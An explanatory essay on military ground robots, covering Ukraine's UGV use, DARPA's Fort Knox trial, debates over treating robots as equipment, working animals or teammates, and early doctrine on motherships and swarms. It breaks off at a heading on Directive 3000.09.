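# Robots in military teams: doctrine, command, interfaces and the absence of feeling

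## What are military robots, and what do they do today?

A military robot is an uncrewed machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them. A soldier may drive it from a distance, or its own software may do part of the work. The term includes aircraft and boats, but the machines that come closest to ordinary soldiers are uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs). Most look like a low cart on wheels or tracks. They carry ammunition forward and wounded soldiers back, lay and clear mines, and some have a machine gun on top. American forces used thousands of them in Iraq, mainly against roadside bombs, and over 2025 and 2026 Ukraine has spread them to almost all its brigades.

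*Autonomy* is the degree to which a machine carries out a task without human input. The term applies to a task more than to a machine, because the same vehicle may follow a track by itself but be useless at telling a soldier from a tree stump. The lowest level of autonomy is *remote operation*, in which a person steers the machine the whole time over a radio link or a cable while looking at a screen.

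The military terms describe how people in an army divide up decisions. *Doctrine* is the principles and procedures that an armed force writes down and teaches so that units that have never met can fight in a common way. *Command* is the authority to decide and give orders, and the responsibility that goes with it. *Control* is directing and checking how others carry out those orders. A captain exercises command when she orders a platoon to hold a bridge, and control when she radios an hour later to have one of its machine guns moved. Under *mission command*, a superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. The *commander's intent* is a short statement of the purpose, method and desired end. Subordinates exercise *disciplined initiative* when they make decisions that serve this intent and stay within its limits. The scheme depends on subordinates who can understand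 a purpose, so a machine that steers itself fits it awkwardly.

### One supply run, and who decides what

In late October 2026 the Lava regiment, a drone and robot unit of Ukraine's National Guard, announced that one of its UGVs had covered 93% of a 20-kilometre supply route without an operator. A soldier drove the other 1.4 kilometres. Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator* (2026) describes the procedure. First, another robot travels the route and builds a three-dimensional model of the ground with a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The supply vehicle then navigates by that model. Its cameras detect the road, the verges and any obstacles, and its software decides how to move. The operator can change the route or set the speed for particular stretches, and drives only where necessary.

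Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's UGV battalion, said that "the operator stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher". He wants one dispatcher to look after several vehicles at once. 24 Канал's *Уперше український НРК з ШІ здійснив місію в бойових умовах* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same run, notes that driving by hand requires long concentration and that a mistake can wreck the mission.

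The regiment didn't mention a weapon. If someone bolted a machine gun to the vehicle, as Ukrainian units do with others, the driving software would stay the same, and the builders would have to decide separately who fires. In an American trial at Fort Knox, also in October 2026, the vehicles moved and looked for targets by themselves, but an operator had to approve each engagement. An armed supply vehicle built this way would steer round a shell hole without being told to. If its camera picked up a figure at the tree line, it would stop and send a picture to the operator, who would decide whether to shoot.

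These arrangements are usually described in terms of a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human is *in the loop* when the machine cannot act until a person approves, as with the weapons at Fort Knox. A human is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as Kopach's dispatcher does with the driving. A human is *out of the loop* when the machine completes the cycle with nobody in a position to stop it.

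Milwaukee Independent describes a possible example of the last of these, a robotic air-defence system from Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps that can track and engage aerial targets autonomously. The human is out of the loop if the crew switches that mode on and walks away, but on the loop if someone sits beside the system ready to press the stop button. Whether a vehicle is autonomous therefore depends on the task and how the crew uses it.

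### How armies came to have them

Singer (2009), in *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, traces American military robots back to radio-controlled aeroplanes in the First World War. Ground robots made little progress for most of the century. In 1980 the US Army planned a robotic anti-tank vehicle, essentially an off-the-shelf all-terrain buggy with missiles, but Congress cancelled it because the buggy seemed too small to take on Soviet tanks. The military wrongly concluded that Congress objected to arming robots at all, and according to the robotics scientist Robert Finkelstein this "kept weapons off for almost a decade". Most ground systems of the period relied on long fibre-optic wires, so an enemy could disable one by cutting its wire.

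The US Army had converted a handful of M-60 tanks into uncrewed mine clearers by the 1991 Gulf War, but it left them behind when it drove into Iraq. The navy's small Pioneer drone spotted targets for battleship guns, and one group of Iraqi soldiers who saw it coming waved bed sheets and undershirts to surrender. Singer calls this the first time in history that soldiers surrendered to an unmanned system, and it happened decades before similar claims from Ukraine. In 2000 Senator John Warner had Congress require that a third of ground combat vehicles be driverless by 2015, but the military did not meet that requirement.

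The military brought ground robots into service because of roadside bombs, which caused 40% of American troop deaths in Iraq. The 2003 invasion force had no ground robots. There were 150 by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later, and about 12,000, of nearly two dozen types, by the end of 2008. A typical one was the PackBot, a 42-pound tracked machine costing just under $150,000. Bomb-disposal soldiers drove it up to a suspicious object, looked through its zoom camera and took the bomb apart with its gripper. They mostly operated it by remote control, though it could return to its starting point on its own.

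Its rival, the Talon, had an armed version called SWORDS, with a gun mount in place of the arm. Singer describes it as the first armed robot designed to roam the battlefield. It had very little intelligence of its own. A soldier drove and aimed it by radio or through a fibre-optic wire, and it could not reload itself. Most of the 12,000 robots were also remotely controlled.

### Ukraine in late 2026

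Small attack drones have made the ground near the front in Ukraine close to impassable for trucks. Pilots fly these "first-person view" (FPV) drones through an onboard camera and hunt anything that moves. Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and both problems push the army towards unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs). The Defence Ministry counted 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). 24 Канал's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026) lists the ministry's figures for the months in between. The count rose every month, and the total for the ten months was about 171,000.

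Those figures come from a reward scheme. A unit logs each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield-awareness software, and earns points to buy drones and other equipment. This gives units a strong reason to record every trip, so some of the growth may reflect better record-keeping. The figures also leave out vehicles that never arrived, because they count only successful missions. Still, a fourfold rise in nine months is hard to explain by better record-keeping alone, and brigades' own accounts also suggest real growth.

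Most of these missions are supply runs. A logistics UGV carries 200 to 600 kilograms, while an infantryman can carry about 20 over any distance, according to TechRadar's *UGVs are the new future of warfare*. The 3rd Assault Brigade, probably the most enthusiastic user, reportedly moved more than 200 tonnes in one month, and Colonel Anatolii Kulykivskyi says robots handle 70% of its front-line logistics. Both figures come from a Lowy Institute analysis. It also includes a soldier's account of one Termit vehicle that made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours a trip.

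*To protect soldiers, Ukraine uses remote-controlled vehicles for dangerous missions*, a September 2025 Associated Press story carried by AM 920 The Answer and other outlets, describes one such trip. Running the vehicle took two soldiers. One steered with a joystick and, because the vehicle had no camera, the other, call sign Akim, flew a drone above it to supply the view. They sent 200 kilograms of ammunition, fuel, water and food several kilometres forward at about six kilometres an hour, and brought the vehicle back. This is a *human-machine team* in the plain sense of people and machines that are assigned to one task and depend on each other to finish it.

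Robots have so far rarely been used to evacuate casualties, though the practice gets a good deal of attention. In UA.NEWS's *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026), soldiers of the Lava regiment estimate that robots carry out up to 0.3% of all medical evacuations. The ministry's monthly total combines logistics with evacuation, which obscures how small the evacuation share is. A slow vehicle on open ground is an easy target, and a platoon commander with the call sign Miami told the Associated Press that some of the wounded refuse to leave on one. In December 2025, Kyrylo Veres, commander of the K-2 drone regiment, described robotic evacuation as a last resort in Verkkouutiset's Finnish news report *Etulinjassa on pian maarobottien ruuhkia*.

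Robots also carry out attacks. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the 3rd Assault Brigade's strike UGV unit, estimates that his unit has carried out more than 100 strike operations, and TechRadar relays his claim that these destroyed troops, shelters and command posts. Some UGVs are large bombs on wheels. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, a cheap vehicle that travels a few hundred metres can flatten a fortified position and free the artillery for deeper targets. The institute also reports that an armed UGV from the 3rd Assault Brigade held a fighting position for over a month.

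Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general, describes the widest use yet in Operation Vivaldi, the Ukrainian counter-offensive around Lyman that Kyiv made public in September 2026. The 3rd Corps used heavy bomber drones to carry UGVs to the flanks and rear of Russian positions to target enemy drone crews, and used other UGVs to breach obstacles ahead of the infantry. Much of this comes from the corps's own videos and summaries. Ryan thinks they show that robots joined the infantry, artillery and engineers in one plan and did not replace them.

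In the spring of 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that ground robots had captured a Russian position without soldiers for the first time in the war. TechRadar, which places a mission of this kind in the Kharkiv region in 2025, quotes him as saying that the occupiers surrendered and that Ukraine used no infantry and suffered no losses. His claim leaves open whether soldiers controlled the robots remotely. An earlier "all-robot" assault, near Lyptsi in December 2024, combined dozens of UGVs and drones for surveillance, mine clearing and machine-gun fire, but Ryan notes that the vehicles needed human operators throughout. Trench Art's *One of Ukraine's First Ground Combat Robots Was a Radio-Controlled Toy Car* also reports that the attack was not entirely unmanned.

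Nearly all of this appears to be remote driving, though nobody has published a percentage. Jacob Parakilas, in RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), writes that ground robots are mostly still remotely operated, and that what autonomy they have tends to serve a specific task, such as highlighting enemy positions. The Lava regiment presented its self-driven run in October as the first of its kind in combat. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reports a rival claim from the manufacturer Tencore, which had earlier called its own summer mission only "maybe" the world's first. Since a self-driven trip was still news in the autumn of 2026, a person must have steered the great majority of October's 31,398 missions.

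Some coverage overstates how autonomous these robots are. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* reports that a Lava robot travelled nearly 20 kilometres without human intervention, but if this is the October run, the regiment's figures contradict it. The article also reports that Danylo Tsvok, head of the Defence Ministry's AI centre, said the goal is effectiveness on the battlefield, not 100 percent autonomy.

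Prices and losses vary so widely that averages mean little. TechRadar gives a typical UGV price of about $30,000, or $50,000 with a Browning machine gun, without naming a source. The Associated Press story in Newsday gives a range of about $1,000 to $64,000, and according to The Independent's copy, Miami's platoon was paying roughly $9,700 a vehicle. Even cheap vehicles become expensive when a platoon loses three or four in a week. TechRadar also reports, again without naming a source, that 10 to 15% of deployed robots are lost in battle and that crews repair many of them. Veres puts the chance of destruction at around 90% in the worst places. Both figures could be true, since commanders presumably send most vehicles where they have a decent chance of arriving.

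Figures for the Russian side are even less reliable. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 (Vivdych, 2026), but the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally since 2022 stood at 3,213 on 23 November. The total since 2022 should be at least as large as the total for 2026 alone, so either the two counts measure different things (a hit does not always destroy the robot) or at least one of them is wrong.

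Ukraine plans to acquire many more unmanned ground vehicles. Zelensky ordered 50,000 for the military in April 2026, and Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that month that the ministry would contract 25,000 in the first half of the year, according to UNITED24 Media. These figures are orders and plans, so they are weak evidence of how many vehicles have reached the front.

### The trial at Fort Knox

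The American work involves few vehicles and no enemy, but far more autonomy. On 15 October 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, sent four UGVs to look for targets on a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky. The trial was part of RACER, a programme that has spent five years working to make vehicles drive themselves off-road at least as fast as a human driver would.

OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish report based on a US Army article, describes how four autonomous DARPA vehicles searched for targets at Fort Knox. The operator received a simulated tip based on satellite images, marked a grid over a passable corridor, and assigned the mission. One vehicle drove ahead while three waited. Halfway up a hill, it detected a possible target and stopped for orders. Two others moved up to cover it. A simulated rocket then hit a target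 about 275 metres away on a nearby hill, and the last vehicle came forward. Three of the four carried a drone in a closed box.

For each detection, the operator received a cropped image of what the robot had seen. Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, described the movement, detection and tracking as autonomous. "But they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger," he said in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. The operator could therefore veto a shot, but was judging images that the software had already selected.

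The US military's European Command, which wanted to send robots out beyond its forward troops, probably requested the trial. Tom's Hardware attributes the request to European allies, but OKDIARIO, whose account follows the army's article, names the command. The developers who ran the test consider the vehicles ready for deployment, including on supply runs, but they are judging from a demonstration with a simulated enemy. They planned another test with serving soldiers for December.

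### What still holds them back

Most ground robots have wheels or tracks because these are simple and cheap, and spare parts are easy to find. An infantryman carrying a load can climb a wall, jump a ditch or wade a stream. Parakilas points out that robots still cannot match this, especially on broken ground under fire.

They are also slow and visible. At six kilometres an hour, the speed of Akim's supply run, a 20-kilometre route would take more than three hours. Parakilas estimates that the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves in the zone they cross. Veres says the danger rises significantly after dark, because the enemy can detect robots from quite far away. A soldier of the 3rd Assault Brigade told the Milwaukee Independent that as soon as a robot rolls out to the front line, all the enemy's FPV drones go for it.

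The harder problem is keeping a remotely operated vehicle continuously connected to its operator. Radio works at a distance, but the enemy can jam it by drowning the signal in noise, and hills or bad weather can interrupt it. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but its length limits how far the robot can go, and a blast or rough ground can cut it, which repeats the scissors problem of the 1980s. Veres names communications equipment as a major bottleneck. He says some Russian operators cope by staying close to the vehicle. In about 70% of the cases his side has observed, a technician was physically nearby, which removes much of the benefit of using a robot.

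Autonomy would make robots less dependent on a constant link, for example through the Starlink satellite network, and the Lava regiment gives this as one of its main reasons for trying it. But driving across a battlefield takes a great deal of computing. An onboard computer makes each vehicle more expensive and complex, which is a problem when so many are destroyed, while computing elsewhere requires a link again. The Ukrainian method reduces the computing needed by scanning the road beforehand, but another robot has to travel the same dangerous road first. The RACER vehicles read the ground with their own sensors as they go, which is more useful in unfamiliar country, though so far DARPA has shown this on training ranges.

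Another drawback of remote operation is that, as Parakilas observes, it does not drastically reduce overall personnel requirements. It does move people out of danger, so the operator survives when the robot is destroyed.

### What "intelligent" and "unfeeling" mean here

People call these machines intelligent in a fairly narrow sense. Software turns camera and laser readings into a picture of where the vehicle can go, chooses a path, and sometimes marks shapes that look like targets. DARPA makes a stronger claim for RACER, saying that its software reasons and reacts much more like a human driver and anticipates what is likely to happen next even when information is incomplete. If that is accurate, it is a real advance, but only in driving. At Fort Knox the vehicles' purpose came from the operator, who assigned the mission, and the vehicle on the hillside stopped and waited for a decision.

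"Unfeeling" means the machine has no fear, anger, pity, fatigue or pain. Soldiers mostly talk about this as a convenience. Singer writes that the gun on SWORDS sits on a stable platform, so breathing and heartbeat do not disturb the aim, and that it "doesn't get nervous in a sticky situation". Akim likes that a robot never gets tired, and Zinkevych says that "robots don't bleed". Whether the absence of feeling makes war more or less humane is a separate and much older argument.

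But a soldier aimed the SWORDS gun, and soldiers with a joystick or a screen still control nearly all the UGVs in Ukraine. Oleg Fedoryshyn, head of research and design at the Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid, whom TechRadar also quotes, says that watching an area for 24 hours is easier from a safe place 50 kilometres away, where an operator can hand over to a colleague. The vehicle stays in place while the operators work in shifts, because they get tired. The machine has no feelings, but for now the people operating it can still get frightened or angry, or take pity on someone they see on the screen.

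## Is a robot equipment, a working animal or a team member?

An army has established ways of managing most of what it takes into the field. A truck has a licensed driver and a maintenance schedule, a patrol dog has a handler, and a private has a sergeant. A UGV that finds its own way along a track could be treated as equipment, an animal or a soldier, and the army has to choose one before it can settle who trains with the machine and who answers for it. Lieutenant Colonel Stuart Hatfield, who ran the US Army's branch for soldier systems and ground robots, expected a move from "a dumb robot being a tool to it becoming a member of the team", according to Roll Call's *Robots to Become US Army Squad Members?*. He wanted to know whether a squad with robots could cover more ground and do more on a 72-hour operation.

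An invented incident helps show what the choice changes. A supply UGV is following a track at night, using a model of the ground that another robot made six hours earlier. A shell has since brought a tree down across the track. The software routes the vehicle around the tree through a field gateway, where it stops because its camera images no longer match the model. The gateway is the only way out for an armoured ambulance carrying a wounded soldier. The operator is busy with two other vehicles and takes eleven minutes to notice the alert and back the robot out manually. The soldier survives. An inquiry later finds that the manufacturer had updated the navigation software the week before.

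### A piece of equipment

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks a robot is equipment, however clever its software. In *Human Centered AI* (2021), he rejects the idea that autonomous machines can replace human responsibility, and he dislikes the stock picture of a human shaking hands with a robot. He calls such machines "tele-bots", meaning devices under human control.

Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that designers can combine a lot of automation with a lot of human control in the same machine. On this view, a vehicle that picks its own path can still be equipment, like a truck. His example is the Mars rovers, which he describes at more length in *Hitting the Books*. They detect obstacles and precipices and plan ways round them, while dozens of operators in California control their various systems. Similarly, people don't regard the Lunar Module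 as Neil Armstrong's partner, although he had ample automation when he landed on the Moon.

Shneiderman considers the point especially important in armed forces, because a chain of command has to consist of people who can answer for what they did. He notes that the US Air Force stopped calling its drones "unmanned" and began calling them "remotely piloted" to make clear that somebody was responsible. He also thinks that treating robots as teammates leads to bad designs. One team built a rescue robot that texted its operators descriptions of what was in front of its camera, as a human colleague might do by radio, although a photograph would have given them more detail faster.

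If the robot in the gateway is treated as equipment, it is a vehicle with a fault. Any soldier with the right licence may operate it. The operator files a fault report and gives the logs to a technician. The inquiry blames the operator if he ignored the alert, the officer who gave him three vehicles if nobody could have watched them all, and the manufacturer if the update was bad. Technicians then correct the software on every vehicle of the type, because they all run the same software.

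Treating a robot as equipment works well when something has broken. When a truck ends up in the wrong place, normally either the driver put it there or a part failed. But the robot ended up in the gateway although no part had failed and no person had chosen that spot. An inquiry that looks only for a driving error or a defective part may find neither, even though anyone who had often watched this software deal with a blocked road could have guessed what it would do.

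### A working animal with a handler

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, bases his argument on behaviour of this kind. He defines artificial intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its surroundings without full knowledge or resources. A system that adapts this way will rarely be wholly predictable, and the methods behind the most capable systems also make it hard to see why they produce a particular output. Engineers can add software that explains the output, but soldiers have to trust the explanation too.

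Soldiers already work with military dogs, which fit this description. The dogs are capable and trainable, but nobody can see into their minds, and they sometimes disobey. Wood therefore wants armies to treat the people who work with such systems as handlers rather than "users". He prefers this comparison to two others. Some writers have likened autonomous weapons to child soldiers, which brings in the wrongs of using children and suggests far more unpredictability than any lawful weapon could have. Others speak of centaurs, half man and half horse, but a centaur is a single creature, and the worry is that these systems may act while the human is looking elsewhere.

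Wood compares robots to dogs. A dog's body limits what it can do, as hardware does for a robot, and its training shapes how it carries out a task. A hunting retriever told to fetch something will run straight to it, whereas a guide dog will fetch the same object while keeping its owner out of danger. His main claim is that people's trust in a dog rests much more on familiarity than on technical knowledge. A pet's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, and an experienced tank commander can sense that something is wrong with his vehicle before he can say what.

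Under Wood's scheme, a handler starts working with the system while engineers are still training it. He learns what data they use and which mistakes the system makes, and he tries to trick or break it. In the field, officers give their orders to the handler, who decides whether the system can lawfully be used there and calls it off if not. Afterwards he helps the technicians find what went wrong, and he has a say in any retraining.

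In the gateway case, this handler would know from earlier blocked roads that the software enters gaps and then stops in them, and he might have refused to send the robot out on a six-hour-old model. He writes the report and includes what he noticed beforehand. He is also the first to take the blame, because it was his job to judge when the machine could operate on its own. Technicians then repair the software with him present.

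Wood calls his account a sketch, and he argues for it without testing it on soldiers. Even the evidence about dogs is mixed. He concedes that owners don't always predict a dog's behaviour well, although they can tell when something is wrong with the dog.

The comparison is weakest where it relies on the dog's feelings. Fear may make a dog bolt or bite, but it also shows, so a handler who sees the ears go back can hold the dog before anything happens. A robot has no fear, and Wood lists other causes for its mistakes: programming errors, jamming, and training data that is bad or that an enemy has poisoned. A vehicle trained on flawed data may drive smoothly until it goes wrong. For the handler to have a feel for the vehicle, designers have to give him something to read on the screen.

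A robot also has no attachment to its operator, but this matters less than it first seems. Wood points out that nobody can buy a trained dog and expect it to obey, because the buyer has no authority over it and doesn't know it. A UGV will respond to whoever has the controls. A new operator is still unfamiliar with the machine, but he doesn't have to win its obedience, which makes it easier to hand over between shifts.

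Software creates two further problems. Wood points out that a robot's mistake, unlike most mistakes by dogs, may be a sign of a flaw in every machine on the same network, and he concludes that armies must tie these systems more closely to their handlers. The risk of a shared flaw is also a good reason to repair robots as equipment, because a handler who gets his own robot to avoid gateways has done nothing for the rest of the fleet. The second problem is that a manufacturer can replace a robot's software, and nothing comparable happens to a dog. The handler in the gateway case had months of experience with a version that the manufacturer had replaced a week earlier.

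But a program can survive the loss of its vehicle. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the program and treating the vehicle as expendable, partly so that soldiers don't take risks for a machine they have grown fond of. A Ukrainian platoon that loses three or four vehicles in a week would gain very little from familiarity with any one of them.

### A team member in function

In *From Tools to Teammates*, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) forecast that autonomous systems will become as integral to what a unit achieves as the soldiers beside them, and so be "de facto team members" in a functional sense. They interviewed 17 serving Australian officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian expert.

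That is their own forecast, and their interviewees were mostly more cautious. One described the human as still in charge, "with machines doing the bidding". Officers generally preferred to talk about optimisation and were uneasy about replacement. The sample includes nobody below the rank of major, so it leaves out the corporals and lieutenants who would work with the robots every day. The interviews also took place before Ukraine put UGVs into almost every brigade.

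The argument for the forecast is that soldiers will depend on the robots. The Australian Army has a concept for an infantry company of about 100 soldiers that, with its robots, would have the combat power of a present-day battlegroup, which is built around a battalion several times the company's size. The soldiers would have to plan around the robots' choices as they do around one another's, and the company could not do its job if the robots stopped. Few people would describe a truck as a team member, because its driver makes the choices. Thinking of robots as team members also pushes planners to divide up the work deliberately. Neads and colleagues quote a British military warning that automating everything possible and leaving people the rest produces systems that are cheap but less resilient.

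They don't discuss an incident like the one in the gateway, but a commander who took their view would have everyone who shares the ground train with the robot. That would include the ambulance crew, who would practise meeting a stopped robot and learn how to get it moved. The whole unit would hold the debrief, and the operator, the ambulance driver and a technician would go through the log together. The repair would cover procedure as well as software, since the ambulance crew had no way to tell the robot or its operator that they needed the gateway.

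In a fatal accident at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft. According to Neads and colleagues, inquiries pointed to technical failures in the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, but also to a design and a doctrine that favoured the automatic process over the operator's decision. New identification equipment would have fixed only part of the problem, so a repair may also have to change the design and the doctrine.

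A purely functional definition is too broad. Neads and colleagues say that satellite navigation and an autopilot, to which aircrew routinely delegate tasks, can count as part of a human-machine team. If so, air forces have had machine team members for decades, and a commander learns nothing from the term about what is new in a self-driving UGV.

Soldiers also expect a team member to share the danger as well as be useful. Neads and colleagues cite work on the specialists who direct air strikes from the ground. These specialists consistently prefer crewed aircraft to drones for strikes in support of ground troops, partly because a drone has no "skin in the game" and has no obligation to the soldiers below it. A shell can destroy a UGV, but the UGV loses nothing that it values, and the army buys it to be expendable. To make up for a shortage of soldiers in a long war, robots would have to be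 cheap and do most of the fighting, or at least take most of the losses, and armies do not, at least officially, recruit people on those terms.

Nobody can punish a robot, either. If a private had parked in the gateway and wandered off, his sergeant would have reprimanded him. The private might have been ashamed, or at least more careful next time, and others in the platoon would have taken note. A technician can lock a robot out of service or retrain it, and retraining may well prevent a repeat more reliably than a reprimand. But an ambulance crew who waited eleven minutes with a wounded man want somebody to answer for the delay, and neither measure gives them that. If a commander spreads the blame across the whole team, there is a risk that nobody will answer for it.

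In practice, soldiers seem to be less forgiving of mistakes by machines than by colleagues. A lieutenant who misreported his position would probably get another chance. But when a new digital map system showed some friendly units in out-of-date positions during a British exercise because it lacked bandwidth, the staff began checking every position by radio and eventually went back to paper maps.

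### The dispute over the word

The argument over whether to call machines "teammates" is older than the current machines, and the Stanford psychologist Clifford Nass took part on both sides. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports a laboratory experiment with 56 people. Some were told that they and their computer depended on each other, and they treated the computer as a team partner. Since this was a mid-1990s computer, the result suggests that a machine has to do very little to be treated as a teammate. Shneiderman objects to the conclusion designers drew from this work, that machines ought to be social because people respond to them socially. He calls this inference "Nass's fallacy".

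Nass later wrote with his student Victoria Groom that "robots fail as teammates". As Shneiderman quotes them, they argued that calling a robot a teammate leads people to expect it to fill a human role, and people react badly when it can't. Researchers who share this view mainly say that robots lack self-awareness and robust *mental models*, the working picture each team member has of the job and of what the others are trying to do. A human driver who had stopped in the gateway, for example, would have seen the ambulance, understood that it needed to get out, and moved.

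Shneiderman adds a warning from Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who thinks human-like robots encourage people to misuse them out of attachment, expect them to take responsibility, and misjudge their purpose. Shneiderman also cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who with colleagues listed ten requirements a machine would have to meet to work as well as a human teammate, including being predictable and able to negotiate about goals.

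Some engineers have treated the missing mental model as a problem to solve. In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, Gervits, Thurston and colleagues implemented a computational framework that gives robots shared mental models, to improve the performance of human-robot teams. A UGV with such a model might represent the ambulance's route and its own position blocking that route. That would answer the practical half of the objection. It would not give the robot a sense of self, but the robot may not need one to clear a gateway.

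Others question whether a teammate has to be like a human. In *Tools or Teammates?*, McCarthy (2023) asked an online forum of specialists in how people work with machines whether machines are tools or teammates. Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University defined a team as members with different roles who depend on each other and work towards a common goal. Animals meet that definition, and she suggested thinking of machine teammates as another species, though she was clear that this does not put machines in charge. Michael Rayo of Ohio State University thought "tool" was a dangerous word as well, because it hides how software that interprets data changes the thinking of the person who reads its output. For example, the operator in the gateway case had probably come to rely on alerts, and looked at whichever vehicle had raised one most recently.

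Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University doubted that either label helps. If he introduces an uncle who has had a stroke and explains that the uncle understands everything but can't always find his words, people wait for the uncle to finish because they have an accurate idea of what he can do. By the same reasoning, the ambulance crew needed to know that this robot stops when its camera images don't match its map, and how to get it out of the way. They could have learned both without deciding whether it was a colleague.

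Even Shneiderman says that users should feel fine about describing their computers as teammates. He objects to designers who copy human abilities and neglect what computers do better. Cooke doesn't want machines to imitate people either, which narrows their disagreement considerably.

### What depends on the choice

Who is responsible depends very little on whether the robot is called equipment, a working animal or a team member. Shneiderman, Cooke and Wood all leave people in charge. Wood recommends that handlers view their systems as teammates, whatever the systems really are, but he still wants the handler to answer for the result. An inquiry into the gateway would look for a responsible person whichever label was used, though how a court would divide the blame is a separate matter.

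The label might still affect whom soldiers blame among themselves. Christopher Miller, another contributor to McCarthy's forum, remarked that he blames himself when he hits his thumb with a hammer, but is more likely to blame the robot when a robot spoils something. That is plausible, though he gives no figures. If he is right, there is reason to be careful with the word "teammate" in accident reports, but little reason to control what soldiers call robots in casual conversation.

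Staffing does depend on the choice. Wood's scheme needs one person to stay with a system from its training onwards. Ukrainian units are instead moving towards operators who work in shifts and dispatchers who each handle several vehicles. An army can't easily do both. It could still adopt the easiest part of Wood's proposal and have every operator spend time trying to make the software fail, with a shorter session after each major update. Even that is probably unnecessary for a vehicle steered by joystick the whole way, as most in Ukraine still are, because the operator chooses the path and an ordinary licence covers that.

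However the robot is classified, repairs should follow the equipment model because every vehicle runs the same software. Training for the people around the robot should follow the team model, because an ambulance crew can come across a stopped UGV.

The distinction matters most in deciding how many soldiers a unit keeps. A commander who thinks of robots as equipment will want enough people to carry the ammunition by hand when the vehicles fail, while one who counts robots as team members may accept a company of 100 soldiers to do a battlegroup's work. That company would be badly short of people as soon as the enemy jammed its radio links.

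## What does military doctrine now say about robots?

A company of soldiers that relies on robots needs to know, before its radios fail, who may let a robot shoot, who repairs it, and what it does when nobody can reach it. Armies spread these answers over several kinds of document. Defence ministry *directives* settle what forces may build and use. Strategies and concepts describe the forces an army would like to have. Doctrine in the strict sense covers how units fight with what they already own, and there is still rather little of it on ground robots. The United States publishes a good deal about robots, but most of it sets out permissions and plans rather than doctrine.

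### How an army writes doctrine, and why it comes late

In the US Army, the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth writes the broad manuals, and "centers of excellence", such as those for manoeuvre and artillery, write the detailed ones. The directorate often has to revise a broad manual when a new detailed one comes out. The process used to take years, but according to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’* (2026), the service now hands out new drones in stages and changes the manuals as soldiers learn to use them. Richard Creed, who runs the directorate, said, "As operational forces gain expertise, we can better determine what the doctrine should say."

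Some delay in writing doctrine is unavoidable, because doctrine writers need experienced users and nobody gains experience without equipment. Neglect can also cause delay. Singer (2009), in *Wired for War?*, compared the United States in Iraq with Britain late in the First World War, when the British had a growing number of tanks but no settled idea of how to fight with them. When researchers for DARPA asked American officers what mattered most for the future of robots in war, the officers ranked strategy and doctrine third from last, above only rivalry between the services and the concerns of allies.

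One Army sergeant, for example, told Singer that his unit in Iraq received a Raven, a small reconnaissance drone, but nobody explained how, when or where to use it. The soldiers put an Arabic label on it offering a reward for its return, flew it, and lost it within days. Executives at Foster-Miller, which made the Talon robot, complained that the Army also had no plan for maintaining robots.

The Army has since tried to bring the people who write doctrine closer to the people who choose equipment. Military Times' *Inside the US Army's new modernization mega-command* (2025) reports that the Army merged its Training and Doctrine Command with Futures Command in October 2025. General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, wanted a single headquarters to oversee "the design, build, doctrine and training", according to Military Times' *Army names newly combined futures and training command*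 (2025). That could shorten the delay, but part of the new headquarters has already changed its name and task.

### A mothership or a swarm?

Singer saw two possible doctrines taking shape. In the first, a crewed *mothership* sends out robots and controls them from the centre. His main examples came from the US Navy, which planned small warships that would carry robotic submarines, boats or aircraft depending on the mission. In a 2006 wargame against an opponent resembling China, planners replaced all but 12 of a carrier's crewed aircraft with 84 uncrewed ones, which reportedly tripled the carrier's striking power. An air force general described this style of command as clicking on an aircraft's icon and dragging it to the target.

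In a *swarm*, each robot follows a few simple rules and reacts to its neighbours, without central control. The programmer Craig Reynolds had shown that simulated birds, which he called "boids", could flock convincingly by following three rules: keep your distance, match your neighbours' speed and direction, and head for the middle of the group. A design study described by Singer applied the idea to cheap weapons. Each robot would search almost at random and broadcast any target it found. Others would then gather to attack it, but would move on if enough were already there. The commander would rank the types of target by value and might limit how far apart robots could cooperate, but should then "basically stay the hell out of the way", in the words of the strategist John Arquilla.

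A mothership directs widely spread firepower from one place, whereas the robots in a swarm make their own decisions and gather to attack. Central control makes it clear who is in charge, but if an enemy cuts the link to a robot, the robot probably can't continue its task. A swarm has no single link to cut, but it may attack somewhere its commander didn't want. Singer cites a study of battles since Alexander the Great in which the side using swarm tactics won 61% of the time. This is weak support for robot swarms, since the horsemen and submarine crews who fought that way could think for themselves. Singer thought armies might also combine the two doctrines, with commanders stepping in wherever a swarm began to cluster, but he was unsure which doctrine American forces would choose.

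So far ground forces have mostly built small motherships. The Ukrainian dispatcher who watches several supply vehicles acts as one, as did the operator at Fort Knox. Jamming gives armies a reason to move towards swarms, but American policy treats the two very differently when the robots are armed.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

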